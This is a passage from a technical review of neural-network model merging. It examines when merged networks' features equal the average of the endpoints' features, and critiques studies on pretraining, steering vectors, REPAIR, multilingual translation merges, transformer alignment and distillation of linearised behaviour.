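| Pretraining, from 0 to 20 passes through the data | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 classes, 10 passes of fine-tuning | Improved with more pretraining |
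| Fine-tuning, from 0 to 20 passes | The same, 10 passes of pretraining | Slightly worse once fine-tuning began, with little effect otherwise |
| Share of both fine-tuning sets replaced with pretraining images | ResNet-18, groups of ten ImageNet classes | Improved as the share rose |
| Share of one fine-tuning set replaced with images from the other | The same | Nearly constant |

They conclude that pretraining matters most. "1 minus the cosine" moved closer to zero and the coefficients moved closer to 1 when the models had more pretraining or when the fine-tuning data was more similar to the pretraining data.

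The curvature explanation gives two possible reasons. Pretraining might lead to a flatter region, or it might leave less for fine-tuning to change, so that the endpoints are closer together. Without pretraining, ten passes of "fine-tuning" are training from random weights, which usually moves the weights a long way. The experiments don't separate flatness from distance, but one could do so by stopping fine-tuning at a fixed distance from the start, or by comparing pairs with the same distance between their weights.

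The similarity results are harder to interpret because "1 minus the cosine" is not adjusted for how different the endpoints are. As pretraining images replace more of the fine-tuning data, training pushes both networks less strongly away from their common starting point. Their features may then become more alike, which would lower the score even if merging averages the features no better than before.

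The comparison between the two fine-tuning sets has the opposite problem. If the endpoints' features were more alike when the sets overlapped, a constant score would mean that the normalised gap increased. This objection applies less to the pretraining experiment, because the researchers also measured the cosine between the endpoints, but that experiment covered only one architecture and one pair of small tasks.

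Longer fine-tuning could be expected to move the weights further apart, but its weak effect on the gap would still fit the curvature explanation if most of the movement came early. The endpoints are identical before fine-tuning, so the gap starts at zero, and the slight worsening after the first pass is in the expected direction.

### One gradient step and a steering vector

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied local linearity through single training steps. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a language model's activations, pushes its behaviour towards some concept without changing the weights. Researchers usually compute one by running the model on contrasting prompts, here true and false statements, and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's.

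The researchers compared this vector with the effect of changing the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for one gradient step on judging whether statements are true or false, and recorded how the activations at each layer shifted. For a small enough step δ, the shift is the derivative of the features with respect to the weights, multiplied by δ.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the cosine between the shift and the steering vector peaked at about 0.58, in layers 19 and 20. Two random vectors with the same number of entries (896) would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Adding the shift to the unmodified model's activations raised accuracy on held-out statements by up to ten points, much as adding the steering vector did.

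This links a direction in weight space to a meaningful direction in feature space. The result covers only one model and one task, and a cosine of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the squared length unexplained.

In the same experiment, the alignment collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻³. If the features were linear along the gradient, a step ten times as long would shift them ten times as far in the same direction, and the cosine would not change. So the features of this model can't average exactly on the segment from the original weights to the end of the longer step.

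Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also looked for the scale at which the loss stops being linear. They moved the weights by equal amounts in opposite random directions and split the change in loss into two parts:

F₁ = ½[L(θ + σδ) − L(θ − σδ)],  F₂ = ½[L(θ + σδ) + L(θ − σδ) − 2L(θ)].

The gap for the loss is F₂, the average loss of two endpoints minus the loss at their midpoint. F₁ is half the difference between the endpoint losses, so the normalised gap is |F₂| / (2|F₁|). The linear part, F₁, was larger around σ = 10⁻⁴, and the curvature, F₂, was larger at larger scales. The two are equal in size when the normalised gap is 50%, so the linear part can be larger even when the midpoint's loss is far from the endpoints' average. Random directions can also behave very differently from the line between two fine-tuned networks.

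In another experiment, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested whether the weight directions that help with a task stay the same during training. They trained a transformer with about half a million weights on four digit-sequence tasks, such as copying and sorting. They then trained it on one task until it forgot another, and retrained it on the mixture of tasks for 100 steps to recover the lost skill. At each stage they found the few directions that contained most of the task's gradients.

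Within 100 steps, those directions drifted until their overlap with the starting directions was between 0.12 and 0.17, down from 1 but still far above chance. Retraining restored the forgotten skill to 30% accuracy when it was unrestricted, but only to 10% when every step had to stay within the starting directions.

The drift shows that a fixed set of task directions soon becomes outdated. It is weaker evidence about averaging, because the gradient of the loss can turn even when the features are exactly linear in the weights. For example, if two features equal the weights a and b, and the loss is ½(10a² + b²), the gradient at (1, 1) is (10, 1). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0, 0.9), where the gradient is (0, 0.9). The gradient has turned by about 84 degrees, though these features average perfectly between any two settings of the weights.

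## Where the averaging fails and how it shows

A large normalised gap shows that averaging failed, but not why. The other scores, and how they change with depth and α, help narrow down the cause.

| What the measurements show | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint, the cosine is near 1 but the coefficient halves at every layer | The endpoints use different units | Rescaling each unit |
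| The merged features hardly change from one input to the next | The signal shrinks with depth but the biases do not | Recomputing normalisation statistics or rescaling each unit |
| The endpoints' features suddenly diverge in the last layers | Fine-tuning changed those layers in incompatible ways | Keeping those layers separate |
| The gap is small, but the merged network is bad at both tasks | The endpoints favour conflicting answers | Changing the fine-tuning, or not merging |

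### The right direction but the wrong length

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have one input and two ReLU units in every layer. A passes the input through the first unit of each layer with a weight of 1, and B does the same through the second unit. All other weights are zero. For an input of 1, the features in every layer are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so their average is (½, ½).

At α = ½, the merged network has a weight of ½ on each route. Its features are (½, ½) in the first layer, (¼, ¼) in the second and (⅛, ⅛) in the third. Their direction is right in every layer, but by the third layer they are only a quarter as long as they should be.

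This is the pattern α^ℓ f_A + (1−α)^ℓ f_B that Ito and colleagues reported for very wide, independently trained networks. At other values of α, the direction is wrong too, because the endpoint with the larger share takes over as depth increases. The example gives these scores:

| Layer | Coefficient, α = ½ | Normalised gap, α = ½ | A's share of the mixture, α = ¾ | Cosine, α = ¾ | Normalised gap, α = ¾ |
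|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 75% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 90% | 0.98 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 38% | 96% | 0.96 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 44% | 99% | 0.95 | 35% |

At the midpoint, the coefficient and the normalised gap can distinguish this pattern from averaging, but the cosine can't, because it is 1 in every layer. At α = ¾, a copy of A would have a normalised gap of 25%, so the merged network does worse than a copy from the third layer on.

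Ito and colleagues call the condition behind the pattern reciprocal orthogonality: W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0. If the pattern holds in one layer, the next layer's pre-activations are

(αW_A + (1−α)W_B)(α^(ℓ−1) h_A + (1−α)^(ℓ−1) h_B) = α^ℓ W_A h_A + (1−α)^ℓ W_B h_B,

because the two mixed products vanish. The ReLU then has to treat the two parts separately. It does so if the units that are active in one network stay near zero in the other. The proof leaves out biases.

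Commutativity and reciprocal orthogonality are nearly opposite reasons for features to average. Commutativity is easiest to satisfy when the endpoints A and B are similar, but reciprocal orthogonality requires them to be very different. If they were identical, W_A h_B would be the network's ordinary pre-activations, not the zero that reciprocal orthogonality requires.

The condition is easier to meet in wider networks. Ito and colleagues found that wider networks keep a larger share of their units close to zero, so the active units of two separately trained networks overlap less. A's weights also respond less to B's features, relative to their response to A's own. Merging wide networks at the midpoint worked less well on other images than on handwritten digits. At 16 times the usual width (32 times for ResNet-20), merging lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on pictures of clothing and,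 on CIFAR-10, by 1.3 points for VGG-11 and 2.7 for ResNet-20.

Another possible explanation is that wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. To test this, the researchers moved A's weights in a random direction by the distance between A and B. The wide networks' accuracy barely changed, and their features stayed similar to the originals. But A's and B's features were less similar to each other, even though their weights were the same distance apart. Tolerance also wouldn't explain why the merged features shrink.

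The loss of the pattern under weaker weight decay, mentioned earlier, was clearest in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, when the researchers reduced the coefficient from 0.003 to 0.0001. (A sentence in the paper's appendix associates smaller weight decay with smaller losses from merging, which contradicts this result.)

Multiplying the output scores by a single factor restores their length, and Ito and colleagues used this to bring the merged network's loss close to that of the endpoints. The factor can't correct the uneven mixture at α = ¾ because it multiplies both parts by the same number, so fixing the mixture requires a correction for each unit.

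Batch normalisation may keep the merged features at the scale that averaging requires. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, where Ito and colleagues recomputed the statistics after merging, the features didn't shrink exponentially with depth. Suppose a unit varies in network A but its normalised output is always zero in network B. Recomputed batch normalisation removes whatever factor the merge put on the unit's signal, then applies the merged network's learned gain, which is α times A's. The unit's feature is then α times A's at any depth, exactly as averaging requires. Ito and colleagues compared features only at the midpoint, so their results don't show whether these networks average at other values of α.

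### Features that stop responding to the input

In 2022, Jordan and colleagues described a related symptom called variance collapse, in which the units of a merged network vary less across inputs than those of the endpoints. Averaging normally causes some of this reduction. In the earlier example of a unit with a correlation of 0.4 between the endpoints, averaging lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.84. The merged features indicate failure only if they vary less than the averaged features.

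The spread of each unit can become much smaller in deep networks, because each merged layer receives a weakened signal and weakens it further. In the two-route example, the spread of each unit in the third layer is a quarter of what averaging would give.

Jordan and colleagues' remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit's pre-activations. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) explains that this sets their mean and spread to the interpolated values of the two endpoints. Estimating these values takes a few passes of training data. Earlier work had reported a 16% loss of accuracy from merging standard ResNet18 networks with matched units on CIFAR-10, and REPAIR reduced this to 1.5%. It also helped networks with layer normalisation and networks with no normalisation.

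REPAIR can move features closer to the average or further from it. In the two-route example it matches the average exactly, because a unit with spread s in A and zero in B gets a spread of αs. But it gives the unit with a correlation of 0.4 a target spread of 1, while the averaged feature has a spread of 0.84. If that unit's mean is zero and it averaged exactly before the correction, REPAIR would give it a normalised gap of 15%. A repaired network can therefore be more accurate even though its features are further from the average. Jordan and colleagues note that rescaling goes beyond strict linear interpolation, so a study should score the features both before and after the correction.

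Qu and Horváth's *Vanishing Feature* describes how a merged network's output becomes largely independent of its input when the signal is very weak. Biases help explain this, since merging doesn't shrink them as it does the signal. Suppose each merged layer halves a unit's value, then adds a bias of 0.1. If the unit's values for two inputs start 1 apart, they are about 0.001 apart after ten layers, while the biases contribute about 0.2 to both, so the unit has almost the same value for every input.

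A simple check is to run two very different inputs through the merged network. If their features are nearly identical there but not in the endpoint networks, the merged network has lost the signal that distinguishes the inputs. The cosine between merged and averaged features may not reveal this loss, because it can stay high when both contain the same large constant component.

Two remedies are resetting the batch normalisation statistics and adding skip connections, as in a residual network, which carry the signal past the merged weights. When Ito and colleagues added either skip connections or batch normalisation to their fully connected networks, merging lost less accuracy, but how strongly one network's weights responded to the other's features changed little. This suggests that both help by preserving the signal rather than by making the endpoints more compatible.

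### Late layers that disagree

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, to translate between English and four Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu). Each copy learned a single direction, such as Hindi to English, from 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. The researchers then merged the four copies that translate into English, and separately merged the four that translate from English.

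They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. These are averages over the four languages:

| | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Merge by adding task vectors | 21.4 | 2.4 |
| Best of four merging methods | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Separate fine-tunes, each on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |

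Merging kept about two thirds of the separate models' score when they shared an output language, but at most a fifth when they didn't.

Unlike the very wide networks, these fine-tunes relied on the same units. Gain and colleagues recorded how often each feed-forward unit was active. In the middle and upper layers, the cosine between two fine-tunes' activity rates was typically above 0.98. High cosines are easier to reach because activity rates are never negative, but there is still no sign here that each language had its own set of units.

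The features themselves diverged near the output. The researchers compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way relative to each other. A value of 1 means the arrangements match. The table shows each fine-tune's average CKA with the other three, measured on the text of the translation in the last three layers:

| Fine-tune | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
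|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| English to Bengali | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| English to Tamil | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| English to Telugu | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Hindi to English | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Bengali to English | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Tamil to English | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Telugu to English | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On the English source text, the fine-tunes that translate from English still had a CKA above 0.95 in layer 36. The divergence therefore affects the layer that prepares the output, and only when the output languages differ.

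To test whether the late layers caused the poor translations, the researchers took the best merge from English and replaced its last five layers with those of the model fine-tuned for the target language. The average BLEU score rose from 3.6 to 7.2. Replacing five randomly chosen earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. So the last layers matter more than the others, but restoring them recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The rest of the loss may come from the earlier merged layers, whose features differ from those the restored layers were trained on.

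None of these measurements compares merged features with averaged features. CKA compares the endpoints with each other, and its value doesn't determine whether merging averages their features. Swapping a network's hidden units leaves its CKA with the original at 1, but merging the two can fail. Conversely, if two networks differ only in their last layer's weights, the merged network's pre-activations at that layer are exactly the average of the endpoints' pre-activations, however much those differ. The results show where the fine-tunes became incompatible, but not how large the normalised gap was there.

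### Poor accuracy without a gap

A merged model can translate badly even when its scores are the exact average of the fine-tunes' scores. Suppose the next word could be Hindi, Bengali or English. The Hindi fine-tune gives these options scores of (4, 0, 3), and the Bengali fine-tune gives them (0, 4, 3). The average is (2, 2, 3), so the merged model outputs an English word, which neither fine-tune would have produced.

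The translation models may have had this kind of conflict. On the English-to-Hindi test, the Hindi fine-tune scored 29.2 and the Bengali fine-tune 0.06, so the Bengali model had probably stopped writing Hindi. When all the fine-tunes write English, their most probable words are more likely to match, and averaging does less harm.

The poor BLEU scores could mean either that the fine-tunes conflict or that the merge has introduced an error of its own. One way to tell is to give the merged model and the separate fine-tunes the same fixed text, then compare the merged model's scores for the next word with the average of the fine-tunes' scores. If they match, the model is averaging correctly and the conflict is the cause; otherwise, the merge has introduced an error.

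Gain and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The original model was very weak at translating into the Indian languages, so they repeated the experiment with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which it handled better. Adding the task vectors gave an average BLEU of 19.9, compared with 19.4 for the original model and 24.8 for the separate fine-tunes. Merging no longer destroyed the model's ability to translate, but it still lost most of what fine-tuning had added. A single model trained on all four languages also scored 24.8, so a lack of capacity wasn't the reason.

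In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, it is easy to mistake ordinary averaging for a failure. In *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP image transformer on each new task and merged the result with the network from the previous step. They then plotted the merged and previous networks' features for three classes of car. The two sets lay well apart, which the researchers took as a sign that merging distorts the features.

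But averaging also moves features away from both endpoints. At α = ½, perfectly averaged features are halfway between the two networks' features. The plots use t-SNE, which draws similar points close together but doesn't generally preserve distances, so they can't show whether the merged features moved further than that from the previous network's. These merges also used a separate mixing ratio for each weight, so most of the merged networks did not lie on the straight line between the two original networks.

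To correct the mismatch, Phan and colleagues adjusted the merged network's final projection layer to bring its features closer to the previous network's. This raised accuracy on the Office-31 benchmark from 93.79% to 94.05%. If the merged network's features had already been the exact average of the endpoints' features, the adjustment would have moved them away from that average, because it pulled them towards one endpoint.

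### Aligning large networks before merging

A transformer has many symmetries besides reordering its units. For example, rotating the whole residual stream leaves the output unchanged if the weights that read from and write to the stream rotate with it and the normalisation layers are in a suitable form. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used such symmetries to align pairs of separately trained models with up to seven billion parameters.

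The method has two stages. The first reorders units and attention heads and rotates the residual stream to bring the two sets of weights close together. The second uses gradient descent to adjust the continuous symmetries, such as rotations and rescalings. At each step, it merges the two models at a random α, measures the merged model's loss on text, and changes the transformations to reduce that loss. Neither stage changes the function that either endpoint computes.

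The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Each Pythia pair has one model trained on a large text collection and another trained on the same collection with duplicates removed.

| Pair | Endpoints | Midpoint before alignment | Midpoint after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71.3 and 64.7 | 36,100 | 73.3 |
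| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 30,600 | 51.8 |

The second stage, learning the transformations, was essential. Bringing the weights close together in the first stage hardly reduced the loss barrier for most pairs, and for Pythia-410M it raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65. The second stage then lowered it to 0.37. This fits the earlier point that reducing the distance between weights lowers an upper limit on the cross term but doesn't necessarily reduce the cross term itself.

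Li and Shen measured loss, perplexity and accuracy, not features, but their results show that the aligned models' outputs don't average exactly. Cross-entropy is convex in the output scores, so if the scores averaged, the midpoint loss could not exceed the mean of the endpoint losses. It exceeds that mean by 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B and by 1.53 for OLMo-7B. Outputs can also fail to average without producing such a loss barrier.

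The shape of the perplexity curve is further evidence that the scores don't average. As the weights move from one Pythia-6.9B model to the other, the perplexity goes from 13.2 to 9.7 at a tenth of the way, then to 15.7 at the midpoint, 9.8 at nine tenths and 13.0 at the end. If the scores averaged, the loss would be convex along this path, and a convex function can't fall, rise, fall and rise again. The two dips probably occur because the researchers learned the transformations on WikiText's training articles, so adding a little of the other model acts like fine-tuning on similar text.

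Merging hurt performance more on other tasks. Pythia-1B scored 71% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. The aligned merge scored 56%, barely more than the unaligned merge's 54%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Pythia-1B scored 84%, the aligned merge 64% and the unaligned merge 36%.

After such an alignment, features have to be recorded again from the transformed endpoints. Rotating the residual stream changes a model's features but not its answers, so averaging features recorded before the alignment would give a meaningless target.

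### Training networks to average

The features of linearised networks average exactly, but these networks are usually less accurate on single tasks and slower to run. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network to imitate a linearised one in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026).

Both networks start from the same pretrained weights and learn the task together. The ordinary network, the student, is also trained to reproduce the last-hidden-layer features of the linearised network, the teacher. At each training step, the researchers scale both task vectors by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before comparing the features. The student therefore has to match the teacher along the second half of the line from the pretrained weights to the current weights. Another term penalises changes in both networks'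 features on a broad set of reference images.

The researchers tested the result by measuring the features directly. They averaged the features of eight fine-tuned networks and subtracted the features of the network with averaged weights. This difference is the gap for eight endpoints with equal shares, but they summed its absolute entries instead of taking its length. The sum was near zero on all eight image datasets and much larger for ordinary fine-tuning. Imitating the teacher reduced it more than the penalty did.

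The measure isn't normalised, however, so it could also shrink because the endpoints' features became more alike, which probably happened to some extent. The researchers found that each fine-tuned student's features barely changed on images from other tasks, so on any one image, seven of the eight students would have nearly the same features as the pretrained network. Dividing the gap by the typical distance between the endpoints' features would show how much of the improvement came from better averaging.

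The merged networks were also much more accurate. The table shows average accuracy on the eight tasks for ViT-B/32, either with the task vectors added at full strength or with the best common scale:

| Fine-tuning method | Full strength | Best scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% |
| Linearised | 77.4% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary network that imitates a linearised one | 88.3% | 88.3% |

The gap is measured at the average of the eight networks' weights, but the accuracy is that of the full-strength merge. Averaging adds an eighth of each task vector to the pretrained weights, while the full-strength merge adds the whole of each, so the full-strength merge is eight times as far from the pretrained weights in the same direction. A near-zero gap at the average therefore doesn't guarantee that the features still behave linearly at full strength.

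Of the method's two parts, imitation reduced the gap more, but the penalty alone gave merged accuracy closer to that of the full method. For adding task vectors, it seems to matter more that each vector doesn't change what the network computes on other tasks' inputs than that the features average precisely. The method improved accuracy, but each training step on ViT-B/32 took 876 milliseconds instead of 223 and needed about twice the memory. Once trained, the student runs as fast as any other network of its size.
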